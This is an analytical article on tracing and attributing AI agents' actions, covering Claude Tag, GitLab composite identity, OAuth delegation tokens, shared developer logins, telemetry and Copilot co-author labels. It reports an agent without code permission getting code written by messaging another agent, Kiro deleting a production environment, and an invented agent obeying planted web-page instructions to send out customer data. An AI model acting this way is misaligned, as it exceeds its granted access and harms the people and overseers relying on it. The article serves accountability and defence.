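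In November 2025, Anthropic switched the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, during an incident, the agent asked another agent for a fix, which it had not done before. It had found the root cause in a stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it fails), but it had no access to the code and the responsible engineer had not arrived. It wrote in Slack to the internal system similar to Claude Tag, which did have access. The second agent wrote a fix and opened a pull request, which a person reviewed before it went to production. Staff later traced the first agent's decision through its logs, which included its written reasoning.

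Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can access and do, without relying on assumptions about the current model's capabilities. Clinton also considers the controls effective, because the exchange happened in a channel people could see and the code still needed human review. Both points are reasonable, but the original assessment had a weakness, because the agent had no permission to change code and could still get code written by posting in Slack. A company that wants to know what an agent can change also has to consider which other agents will act on that agent's messages. This now matters at Anthropic, where agents regularly message one another in chat channels.

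Reconstructing such a chain requires an identifier at each step that leads back to the previous one.

| Event | Where to find it | What connects it to the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| An alert starts the first agent | Alerting system; first agent's session log | The incident number |
| The first agent asks for a fix | First agent's session log; Slack message | The first session's ID, stored with the message |
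| The second agent writes the code | Second agent's session log; commit | A link to the Slack message that started the session |
| The second agent opens a pull request | Pull request; GitHub's audit log | The commit's identifier and a link to the thread |
| A person approves and merges it | Pull request; GitHub's audit log | The pull request's number |

The connection between the two agents is the easiest to lose. If both post through the same Slack app, the request and the reply appear under one name, and only the session IDs show which agent asked and which wrote the code. The second agent's log also needs to record that the request came from another agent. Otherwise, software that requires a human requester might list the engineer on call, who had not yet arrived.

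Nobody asked for this code change, so the chain has an approver and two agents with owners but no initiator. The first agent's written reasoning helps explain why it sought a fix. The tool calls and Slack message are stronger evidence of what it did, because a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete.

### What channel members can reach through the agent

Giving an agent its own identity changes who can see a company's data. Zweben writes that a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings give Claude that access. A contractor added to an engineering channel to follow a single project could ask for a summary of the source code. GitHub would record that the Claude GitHub App read the repository, and the contractor's name would appear only in Slack.

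The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a critique in August 2026 that calls the problem "authorization laundering". According to the critique, companies rarely keep track of who can use a channel's agent, so access spreads as people join. Akto, a security vendor, has the same text on its site, so the critique comes from a company that benefits from such worries. Tenable, which also sells security software, likewise found that Claude responds to any channel member within the limits set for that channel. Anthropic itself describes this shared access in its setup guide, warning administrators that whatever Claude's account can reach "is available to every member of those channels".

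Zweben answers that administrators can limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may see, and that Enterprise customers can also restrict who may use Claude. This would work if somebody repeated the check every time a person joined. The same article reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start, which is an incentive against such limits. Mistakes can also spread between channels. According to Pluto Security, Claude Tag combines the repository permissions from every bundle that applies to a channel, so a company that grants all repositories at the top level also grants them to the channels it meant to restrict.

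The account identifies the agent, but an investigator still has to find the person who made the request. Agent identity therefore doesn't fully solve attribution, although according to the critique it does, and only authorization is left unsolved. If the thread is no longer available, the investigator can at most list the people who could have made the request, which requires knowing who belonged to the channel that day.

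### The planned user-level check

In June, Anthropic announced plans for two further controls. An "identity-aware overlay" would let Claude act only when the channel's settings and the requesting person's permissions both allow it. Just-in-time grants would let someone approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The overlay could also help with attribution, because the system would have to identify the requesting person before each action and could record who it was.

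Neither control appears to have shipped by early December. The current documentation still says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic's *Release notes* don't mention either control up to 12 November, but this is weak evidence because they also omit a related feature that did ship.

That feature, which the blogger's notes date to 24 September, lets Claude use a person's own connected tools when that person makes a request in a channel. If Dana asks Claude to find a free half-hour in her calendar, Claude first shows her a prompt that only she can see. If she approves, Claude works with her permissions, and the calendar service records the activity under her name. Claude cannot use her calendar for a colleague's request in the same thread or for a routine. According to Anthropic, the channel's shared tools work as before, so Claude can summarise for Dana a document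 that her own account cannot open.

One thread can now lead to changes under two names, the service account's and Dana's. Dana can also save her approval for future requests, and Claude then starts such tasks without asking. This moves some of Claude Tag's work towards the middle of Clinton's spectrum. If a meeting disappears from Dana's calendar, the log will show her name whether she or Claude deleted it, and the details of Claude's work are in a session that only she can open.

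## GitLab and delegated tokens: recording the agent and the person together

The deleted meeting would be easier to explain if the calendar service had recorded Claude alongside Dana. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, records both the agent and the person for most of the work its agents do. It ties each request from an agent to the agent's service account and the account of the person who started the task, and calls the combination a composite identity.

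GitLab (2025) introduced the idea in January 2025. According to GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, it now comes with the Duo Agent Platform, GitLab's system for running AI agents. It applies to external agents and to flows, which are multi-step tasks that agents carry out on the machines that run a project's automated jobs. It does not apply to scheduled flows or to Agentic Chat, the assistant in GitLab's web pages and in code editors. Customers need a Premium or Ultimate licence, according to GitLab's developer page, *Composite Identity*.

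### Access only where both accounts have it

The agent's token belongs to the service account, but GitLab adds the person's user ID to the token's scopes, the list of what the token permits. If Dana's ID is 123, the list includes `user:123`. GitLab allows a request only if both accounts have access.

Suppose Dana, who works at a company called Acme, starts a custom flow that repairs failing tests. GitLab creates a service account for the flow, with a name such as ai-fix-tests-acme, and gives it the Developer role in each project where someone turns the flow on. The projects and roles in this table are invented.

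| Project | Dana's role | Service account's role | What the flow gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | Maintainer | Developer | Developer |
| website | Reporter | Developer | Reporter |
| payroll | Maintainer | none | no access |
| docs | none | Developer | no access |

The flow can access the projects in {billing, website, payroll} ∩ {billing, website, docs} = {billing, website}. In each of these, GitLab applies the more restrictive role, so the flow can push code to billing but only read the website's code.

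The rule stops Dana from using the flow to read the docs project, which is the kind of leak that Claude Tag's shared channels allow. It also stops the flow from using Dana's senior role to get into payroll. The rule does less against prompt injection. A flow can reach every project in the intersection, including one where Dana has never used it, so a malicious bug report in billing could lead it to copy code from the website project. For a group owner, who can open everything, the intersection is the service account's own list of projects.

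### Which name appears where

GitLab puts the two names in different places depending on the record. If the flow repairs a test and pushes the result with Git, the commit might contain these invented lines:

```
author     ai-fix-tests-acme <...>
committer  Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

An audit event from the same run might include these fields:

```
author_name            ai-fix-tests-acme on behalf of @dana-reyes
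human_author_id        123
human_author_name      Dana Reyes
human_author_username  dana-reyes
```

The merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request, lists Dana as its author so that GitLab's default ban on approving your own merge requests also covers code she asked an agent to write. The committer field also names her, because projects can bar committers from approving. GitHub solves the same problem by leaving the bot as the author and not counting approval from the person who asked for the work.

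GitLab justifies its choice by arguing that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it. This is a sensible rule for deciding who may approve a change, but it makes the merge request poor evidence of how the code was written. A list of Dana's merge requests mixes code she typed with code she asked for, and an investigator has to open the commits or the audit events to separate them. The committer field can also mislead a reader who knows its usual meaning, because Dana may never have run a commit command. Git does not check the field, so the bar on committers approving changes works only if the agent's software enters the right address.

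Some records contain only one of the names. When a scheduled flow makes a commit, the service account is both author and committer. GitLab may replace the committer with the server's own identity when it signs commits made through the website or the API. GitLab added the audit event fields in version 19.3, so older entries may lack them. If Dana assigns a service account as a reviewer, the event correctly lists only her, because she made that change herself.

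GitLab has also changed the order of the names. Its early 2025 documentation for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, described the service account as the primary author and the person as the secondary one. The current user guide makes the person the primary author, although the service account still owns the token. When two new settings are on, GitLab also stores the comments an agent posts during a session under the name of the person who started the session. A colleague reading the discussion might then think Dana wrote the agent's comments.

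Suppose someone suspects that the flow's account has read confidential code. GitLab advises investigators to collect three kinds of evidence separately:

- Membership of a project shows that the account could have read the code.
- A session shows that a flow ran, and for whom.
- Request records show what the flow asked GitLab for during the session.

GitLab's audit events for composite requests cover its REST API but not its GraphQL API or Git operations such as cloning a repository. An investigator can find a clone in the log of the job that ran the flow. On servers that customers run themselves, the API log also has a `meta.scoped_user` field that identifies the person behind a composite request. GitLab deletes sessions after a retention period, so a team that needs them for longer has to save copies.

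GitLab also lets several features share one service account, so the same name may appear to have both created and reviewed a merge request.

### The same idea in OAuth

GitLab designed composite identity for its own platform. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, offers a more general way to name an agent and a person together. The relevant extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), defines how a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 8693.

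Suppose build-agent needs to change a file on Dana's behalf. It sends two tokens to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The "subject token" represents Dana and the "actor token" represents the agent. The server checks both and decides whether the agent may act for her. Dana's token can help with this decision, because it may contain a `may_act` field listing who has permission to do so. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for the service that holds the file. With invented values, the contents might be:

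```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "exp": 1793185200,
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "build-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the token's issuer, the service that should accept it and its expiry time. The `sub` field identifies the subject, Dana, and the `act` field identifies the actor, build-agent. GitLab's token reverses the two roles, with the agent as the owner and the person in the scopes. A service that looks for an `act` field would therefore not find the agent in a GitLab token.

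If build-agent passes part of the job to a second agent, test-agent, another exchange can extend the chain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tests.example.com",
  "exp": 1793185200,
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "build-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, test-agent, is making the current request, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. An investigator can read the chain from the inside out and see that Dana's request went to build-agent and then to test-agent.

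The service that receives the token must ignore build-agent when it decides whether to allow the request. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". So if Dana and test-agent can both read the payroll files but build-agent can't, build-agent might still gain access to them by asking test-agent. The authorization server could prevent this by giving the second token narrower scopes, but the standard leaves that decision to each system.

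The standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Their draft proposes six ways of doing so, which differ in how much of the chain each token discloses. Until systems agree on one, an investigator should check how the authorization server builds its chains before concluding that no other agent took part.

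### Delegation and impersonation

RFC 8693 calls this arrangement delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while it uses some of Dana's rights. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Dana. In its example of impersonation, the program sends the subject token without an actor token, and the new token has no `act` field. The service then can't distinguish the agent from Dana, so its log will show the agent's write as Dana's.

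A delegation token and an impersonation token could permit the same write, so a team that tests only whether the agent works won't notice which kind it has. Sending an actor token does not guarantee delegation, because the authorization server determines whether the issued token identifies both parties. The team should inspect an issued token and then the log entry it produces. If the token is an impersonation token, the authorization server's own log may still show which program requested it, but the standard does not require anyone to keep that record.

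The terms are not consistent between products. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how its agents act for signed-in users as "agent-specific impersonation". But the resulting token still contains the agent's ID, so in RFC 8693's terms it is closer to delegation.

### Where the chain breaks

A token that identifies both the agent and the person soon expires, and it helps an investigator only if each service along the way can accept it and logs both names.

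Many services accept only static keys, fixed strings that work until somebody replaces them. If test-agent sends its results to such a service, the request carries neither Dana's name nor the agent's, and the log shows at most which key the caller used. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they do not convey an identity. It suggests that agents exchange their main credential for one that the older system accepts. If a service accepts only a static key, the team can still give each agent its own. That identifies the agent, but finding the initiator requires the session log.

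Other services accept the full token but record only the subject, so the resulting record looks the same as impersonation. GitLab's developers have to avoid this mistake in their own code, because GitLab treats Dana as the current user when a request arrives with a composite token. Any function that records the current user will therefore leave out the agent. GitLab tells its developers to call a separate function that determines whom to credit for each write. The exception is the author of a merge request, who must always be the person.

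Exchanging one token for another can also drop one of the names. GitLab's *Fix composite identity support for dependency proxy access* describes such a fault in the service that stores copies of software packages for a project's jobs. The service exchanged the composite token for a short-lived one that could hold only one user ID, so the link to the person was lost. GitLab then refused access, which made the fault easy to notice. If the service had accepted the request and logged one name, the fault might have gone unnoticed until an investigator needed the other name.

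Companies often put a proxy between their agents and outside services, and if it uses one credential for all of them, the receiving service will log every agent under the same name. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a similar problem in OAuth. Many systems infer the actor from the client ID, which identifies a registered program, but one registration may serve several agents. Kasselman and colleagues add that proxies often end the caller's encrypted connection and open a new one. A service that identifies callers by their connection will then identify only the proxy. Signing each request separately can preserve the agent's identity, because the signature travels with the request. Otherwise, to identify the agent, the company needs a proxy log that shares an identifier with the service's log.

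### Published standards, drafts and products by late 2026

RFC 8693 is a published standard that predates the current generation of agents. Most of the documents that adapt it to agents are drafts, which their authors can change or abandon. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, a participant in the OAuth working group's June meeting, had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable mechanism than one subject and one actor, and called audit a gap in the group's work.

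The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further than most. They report that WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identity of running software, adopted it, and that a working-group draft had replaced the original by 9 September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. The July version mostly explains how to combine existing standards. It requires a unique identifier for every agent, forbids giving the language model access to credentials, and expects audit trails to include the user for whom an agent acts.

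*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on that framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes giving each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If a new agent inherited a deleted agent's identifier, an investigator reading old logs could blame the new agent for the deleted one's writes. The proposal is an individual draft, meaning no working group has adopted it.

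McGuinness's proposal is also an individual draft, and its April version was due to expire on 1 November. It would label each party in a token as a user, a service or an AI agent. The identity company Auth0 already issues tokens with these labels, and its chains can have up to five steps. Services must opt in to receive the labels, and Auth0 warns that programs which expect every subject to be a person may need changes. Customers who adopt the labels now may have to revise their systems if the draft changes. Another proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), expired in February 2026.

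Microsoft has a finished product but uses its own fields. Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts. The product had reached general availability by early May, going by *Service Dependencies* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. When an agent acts for Dana, the token has her ID in `oid` and the agent's in `azp` or `appid`, according to Microsoft. Another field, `xms_act_fct`, includes the number 11 to mark the actor as an agent. Microsoft's list of fields has no `act`, so a service that supports only the RFC format would need extra code to record the agent.

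An Entra agent can also have its own user account, and the token then describes its subject as a user. In the logs of a service that records only the subject, the agent would look like another employee. Entra's audit log avoids this with a field called `agentType`, which distinguishes agents from ordinary users and programs. Microsoft notes that scripts reading the log through its API must send a special header to receive the value for an agent's user account, so an investigator whose script omits the header could miss these accounts.

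Microsoft says Entra also lets a company assign each agent a sponsor and can transfer the role automatically when that person leaves. This helps establish who is responsible for the agent, which a token recording the initiator and the actor does not show.

NIST's work on agents is guidance rather than a standard. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles for such systems, ten in all according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, agents should have identities distinct from the people they work for, be traceable to whoever launched them, and leave a record they cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse,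 which matter here because a stolen delegation token would still identify Dana and her agent.

NIST plans to test the principles in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. In November, the description of Galluzzo's conference session still called the demonstration project "planned".

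## Agents that work under a developer's own login

Delegation needs a server that issues the combined token and a service that records both names. A developer who starts an agent in a terminal usually has neither, but the agent still works because it can use the logins already on the machine. *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to recording the activity of its terminal agent Claude Code, states that the agent has no service account of its own and that its records attribute commands and file edits to the developer who started the session.

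### What the agent inherits

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by checking which user started it. If Dana starts an agent in her terminal, the agent runs as Dana, and so does every command it runs. The agent can open her files and receives a copy of her terminal's environment variables. Command-line tools store Dana's logins in these files and variables so that she doesn't have to sign in for every command. The agent can therefore use the same tools without signing in.

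| What the agent uses | Where the login comes from | Name on the resulting write |
|---|---|---|
| Git | The name and email address in Dana's settings | Dana, as author and committer |
| GitHub's command-line tool | A token the tool saved when Dana signed in | Dana's GitHub account |
| SSH | A key file, or a background program that holds the unlocked key | The account where Dana registered the key |
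| A cloud provider's command-line tool | A saved profile with an account and a role | Dana, or the role she uses |
| A browser | The cookie that keeps Dana signed in | Dana's account on that site |

The agent can use these secrets without reading them. When it runs a command to merge a pull request, GitHub's tool attaches Dana's token. Clinton warns that an agent could likewise use an engineer's browser or cloud command-line tool to delete a production system.

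GitHub's audit log might then contain this invented entry:

```
time                      2026-10-28 11:20:45 UTC
action                    pull_request.merge
actor                     dana-reyes
programmatic_access_type  OAuth access token
hashed_token              Zp4r...
user_agent                GitHub CLI ...
```

If Dana had typed the command herself, only the time and perhaps the `user_agent` field would differ. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, the log includes details of the credential when an action happens outside the website. An investigator can use these details to tell Dana's clicks on the site from commands run in her terminal, but not to tell her commands from the agent's. An agent that controls her browser would leave the same entries as her clicks.

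The `user_agent` field, which names the client software, can hint that an agent sent a request. According to GitLab's *Extend AI-agent detection in the User-Agent header*, GitLab's command-line tool adds "Coding-Agent/" and a name to this header when it finds environment variables set by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or OpenCode. The same page proposes a weaker label, ending in "-terminal", for commands from the terminal inside an AI code editor, because a person may have typed them. Any program running as Dana can set or clear such a variable, so the label is useful for sorting ordinary traffic but not for catching an attacker. It also covers only requests that the tool itself sends, so a plain Git push doesn't carry it.

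GitHub's command-line tool adds a similar label, "Agent/" and a name, when an AI coding agent runs it. The tool's `gh api` command omitted the label until a code change added it, so a missing label doesn't prove that Dana typed a command. Since version 2.91.0, the tool has also sent usage data with an "agent" field, according to Masiero in *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection*. That data goes to GitHub's internal analytics, and users can opt out, so a company investigating Dana's account can't count on it.

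Two-factor login doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's either. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when Dana signs in. GitHub then issues a token or cookie so that she doesn't have to repeat the check for each command, and the agent uses the same one. The check proves only that Dana was present when she signed in, possibly weeks earlier. Some hardware keys require a touch for every signature, which makes it harder for a thief on another machine to use them. But if Dana touches the key to approve her agent's push, the log entry would look the same as one for her own push.

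### An invented example: 60 writes in six hours

Cleaning up after an incident is harder when a developer's actions can't be distinguished from her agent's. In an invented example, Dana and her agent make 60 writes under her login between 9:00 and 15:00. Dana makes 36, and the agent makes 24 in three sessions of 8, 7 and 9. In the last session, the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and follows them, so all 9 writes from that session are suspect. At 15:00 a colleague notices one of the 9, a change that sends customer data to an unknown address.

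The responder starts from that one write and searches for everything connected to it. The results depend on what was recorded in the log. The review times below are based on ten minutes per write.

| | Shared login | Bot identity | Bot identity with session numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to review | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Harmless writes among them | 51 | 15 | 0 |
| Time to review them | 10 hours | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
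| Who stops working when the responder revokes access | Dana and the agent | The agent | The agent |

Only 9 of the 60 writes made under the shared login (15%) are suspect. If the responder undid all 60, that would discard 51 good changes, including 36 that Dana made by hand. Dana can help by listing the writes she remembers, but the responder would then be relying on memory instead of a record, and on the memory of the person whose account is under investigation.

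Revoking the shared login also locks Dana out, so the responder has a reason to wait for stronger evidence, and a hijacked agent can keep working in the meantime. If the agent has its own bot identity, the responder can revoke its access first and investigate afterwards.

These savings depend on the agent being unable to use Dana's credentials. Suppose the team gives the agent a bot account but runs it on her laptop, where her GitHub token is still stored. If the hijacked session makes 4 of its 9 writes with her token, a search for the bot's name returns 20 writes and misses those 4. The programmer who gave each agent its own GitHub App avoided this by also removing personal credentials from the server. Even with a complete list of the 9 writes, the team still has to check later work, because Dana or another session may have built on one of the bad changes before anyone noticed it.

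A second token on Dana's account would provide some of the benefit with little effort. The audit log would still name her for all 60 writes, but the agent's 24 would have a different token hash. The responder could search for that hash and revoke that token without stopping Dana's work. This only helps people who can read the audit log, since the project's public history would still credit everything to Dana. It also fails if the agent can find her first token.

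### How common shared logins are

The most detailed figures come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association that criticised Claude Tag. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports 228 responses from IT and security staff, collected online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the association's analysts interpreted the answers.

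The survey asked how an organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent acts:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Respondents could choose several answers (the total is 174%), so the 43% and 31% may overlap and can't be added to show that three-quarters of organisations share credentials. The percentages are of organisations, not agents. A company with one agent on a developer's login and two hundred on their own accounts could appear in both groups. The data therefore don't support Baron's heading that most agents borrow an identity.

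Using a shared service account avoids implicating an innocent employee, but it puts the actions of several agents and scripts under one name, as in the intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face covered later.

In another widely repeated result, Baron reports that 32% of organisations can "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The other 68% include any that can do so fairly well, but the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, drops the word "very", which makes the result sound worse. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator. Both answers may be accurate, since a team might be able to trace an action with enough effort but not tell at a glance whether an agent or a person took it. Respondents may also have overrated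 their abilities.

Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and Baron does not describe how the association recruited respondents. The answers are also not fully consistent. In one question 18% said they used no agents, but in another only 15% said they had none in production. The survey is good evidence that organisations of this kind commonly run agents under human logins, but the exact share is uncertain.

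When an agent behaves badly, 49% of the organisations disable its identity and 49% revoke its session tokens; these answers also overlap. If the agent uses a developer's login, either step may stop the developer from working too.

### The Kiro dispute

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can be seen as an AI agent's mistake or an engineer's. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers relied on was down for 13 hours, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages involving AI*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the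 person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

Amazon published a reply the next day, confirming a disruption in December but blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role had the wrong permissions, and Amazon argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

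The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible, because the role's permissions allowed the deletion and Kiro decided to carry it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that the engineer would have. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* presents the affair as a question of who, or what, is responsible. An agent cannot answer for its actions to an employer or a customer, so the candidates are the engineer who used Kiro, whoever configured the role, and whoever allowed production changes without a second reviewer.

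To choose between them, an investigator would need to know whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion, because an engineer who approved it is much more answerable for it than one who never saw a request for approval. If Kiro used the engineer's role, as the reports suggest, a log of that role's actions would look the same either way. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default, according to The Decoder. So either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had changed the default, and Amazon's post does not specify which.

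Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which would help with any tool and also adds a second person to the record. After its own series of outages, Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, decided to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for a meeting in March listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in those outages. The rule works only if somebody can tell which changes are AI-assisted. A shared login doesn't record this, so the company has to rely on engineers to declare their use of AI or on labels that the tools add to commits.

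### The case for the person at the keyboard

Clinton's principle that an employee at the keyboard answers for what an agent does under their login has practical advantages. The company already knows how to grant Dana access, limit it and remove it when she leaves, and her agent's access changes with hers. Nobody can blame a bot account that has no obvious owner. The company also avoids setting up separate authentication for the agent. Half of the respondents in Baron's survey estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day to set up and maintain, and another 32% did not know.

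Companies don't seem to have adopted Clinton's principle, though. Only 6% of the organisations in the survey hold the person who started an agent responsible when it does something unintended. The most common answer is security or IT teams (28%), followed by development teams (25%). A developer who expects the security team to be held responsible may not watch an agent very closely.

The argument also depends on the person paying attention. It is convincing when Dana reads each command before allowing it, but weaker when she starts three sessions and goes to lunch. The log will show her name in both cases. She may still be answerable for leaving the agents unsupervised, but that is a different failing from ordering a deletion, and her employer would probably want to treat it differently.

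Clinton accepts that the login is not enough to show who acted. The framework requires that investigators be able to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's in the system they already use for investigations. For agents that use human credentials, Clinton relies on telemetry, a stream of records that the agent's software sends out as it works.

### Joining telemetry to the platform's log

Claude Code and the desktop agent Claude Cowork can both send telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Claude Code's events include a session ID and a prompt ID, which is shared by everything the agent did in response to one instruction. They also include the user's email address if the user is signed in with a Claude account. If the company has turned on tool details, the event for a successful commit also contains the commit's identifier.

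This lets an investigator reconstruct part of the record that would exist under a bot identity. In the example of the 60 writes, the responder could collect the commit identifiers from the agent's events, mark the matching commits in the Git history, and sort them by session. The responder could then check GitHub's activity view to see which pushes brought them in. With complete telemetry, the responder could narrow the 60 writes to the same 9 as with session numbers, but with more work.

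If Kiro had produced similar events, they could also have helped to settle the Kiro dispute. Anthropic's events record how the agent got permission for each tool call. The value `user_temporary` means that the user chose "Yes" at a prompt, and `config` means that the software allowed the call without asking. If Dana once chose not to be asked again about a type of command, later commands of that type in the terminal appear as `config`. The event doesn't identify the rule that allowed the call, so the investigator may have to look for her earlier choice.

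Telemetry can be hard to match to other records. Rebasing, squash-merging or amending commits creates new identifiers that no longer match those in the telemetry. Changes to a cloud setting or a database row have no commit identifier, so the investigator must compare the command and the time with the other system's log. If Dana and her agent ran similar commands in the same minute, this comparison may not show which of them made the change. Anthropic sends only the raw events and leaves the matching to the customer's monitoring system.

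Claude Code also sends no telemetry to a company's collector until someone turns it on, and even then it omits commands and commit identifiers unless the company enables them. Administrators can lock the destination so that developers cannot redirect the events. Developers can still switch off a type of event in their own settings unless an administrator locks that setting separately, and malware running as the developer could presumably do the same.

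When Clinton described Cowork's stream in July, it included the text of prompts by default. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions send only metadata unless the company installs a policy on each device that permits more. The metadata shows that a tool ran, whether it succeeded, and whether a person approved it, but it does not include the tool's inputs. An investigator might therefore learn that Claude changed something at 11:20, but not what the change was.

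Even with the policy installed, some Cowork sessions provide only metadata:

- sessions that someone starts on the web or in the mobile app
- scheduled tasks that run in the cloud
- chats that Claude moves into the cloud, for customers whose chat and Cowork are combined

According to Anthropic, the monitoring settings for Cowork also don't apply to sessions in the desktop app's Code tab, so a company that uses both has to configure Claude Code separately. When a Cowork session runs on a user's computer, the program that sends the monitoring events normally runs there too, so an attacker who controls the computer might be able to stop the events from being sent.

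The Compliance API, which also provides Claude Tag's transcripts, is a better source in this respect. In July, Clinton acknowledged that it did not cover Cowork. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta for Enterprise customers that covers it. For sessions on a user's machine, Anthropic records the conversation on its own servers as the requests arrive, so neither Dana nor malware on her laptop can edit the copy. Anthropic keeps it for six years by default. Claude Code's own transcripts, stored in Dana's home folder, last 30 days by default.

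Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says that transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude runs a script that changes 40 files and prints only "done", the transcript contains the command and the word "done". The transcript API also leaves out several kinds of Claude Code sessions, including those that run in Anthropic's cloud, use an API key instead of an Enterprise login, or go through another company's cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. Developers can therefore stop their sessions from being recorded by changing how they sign in, perhaps without realising it. Transcripts from users' machines exist only from the time the company enables the API, and Anthropic's *Visibility*, part of a course for administrators, says that nobody can fill in earlier gaps.

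An investigator is most likely to misread the telemetry by assuming that Dana herself did anything missing from it. Suppose a thief copies her GitHub token and uses it to make changes from another computer. Claude Code and Cowork would have no record of those changes, and the audit log would list them under her name. Before deciding that Dana made them, the investigator would need to check other evidence, such as whether the network address and client program were ones she normally used. The telemetry would also miss changes made by another company's agent or by a Claude session with monitoring switched off.

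## VS Code and the Copilot co-author line: labels that tools write about themselves

Telemetry and transcripts stay with the company that collects them. Anyone else who wants to know whether an agent worked on a commit usually has to rely on a label in the commit, most often a "Co-authored-by" trailer that the programming tool adds. In spring 2026, Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and for about two weeks the current version credited Copilot with commits it had barely touched or not touched at all.

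### How the default changed

Microsoft introduced the `git.addAICoAuthor` setting in VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). It has three values. With `off`, the original default, the editor adds nothing. With `chatAndAgent`, it adds a Copilot trailer to commits that contain code from Copilot's chat or agent mode. The value `all` also covers inline completions, the short suggestions that appear while a programmer types. VS Code labels only the commits that people make from within the editor, so if Copilot writes a function and Dana commits it from a separate terminal, VS Code adds no trailer.

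Two pull requests in the editor's public repository resolve most of the disagreement between reports of what happened next. Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, changed the default from `off` to `all` in pull request 310226. Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed the change and merged it on 16 April, according to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*. Pull request 313931 changed the default back to `off` and fixed a bug in how the editor detected Copilot's involvement.

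| Date in 2026 | Event | What Microsoft's release notes told users |
|---|---|---|
| March | Version 1.110 adds the setting | The default is `off` |
| 16 April | Vasyura merges 310226 | (no release that day) |
| 22 April | Version 1.117 | Nothing about the new default |
| 29 April | Version 1.118 | Copilot is now a co-author by default for chat and agent work |
| 6 May | Version 1.119, due to include 313931 | Nothing about the reversal |

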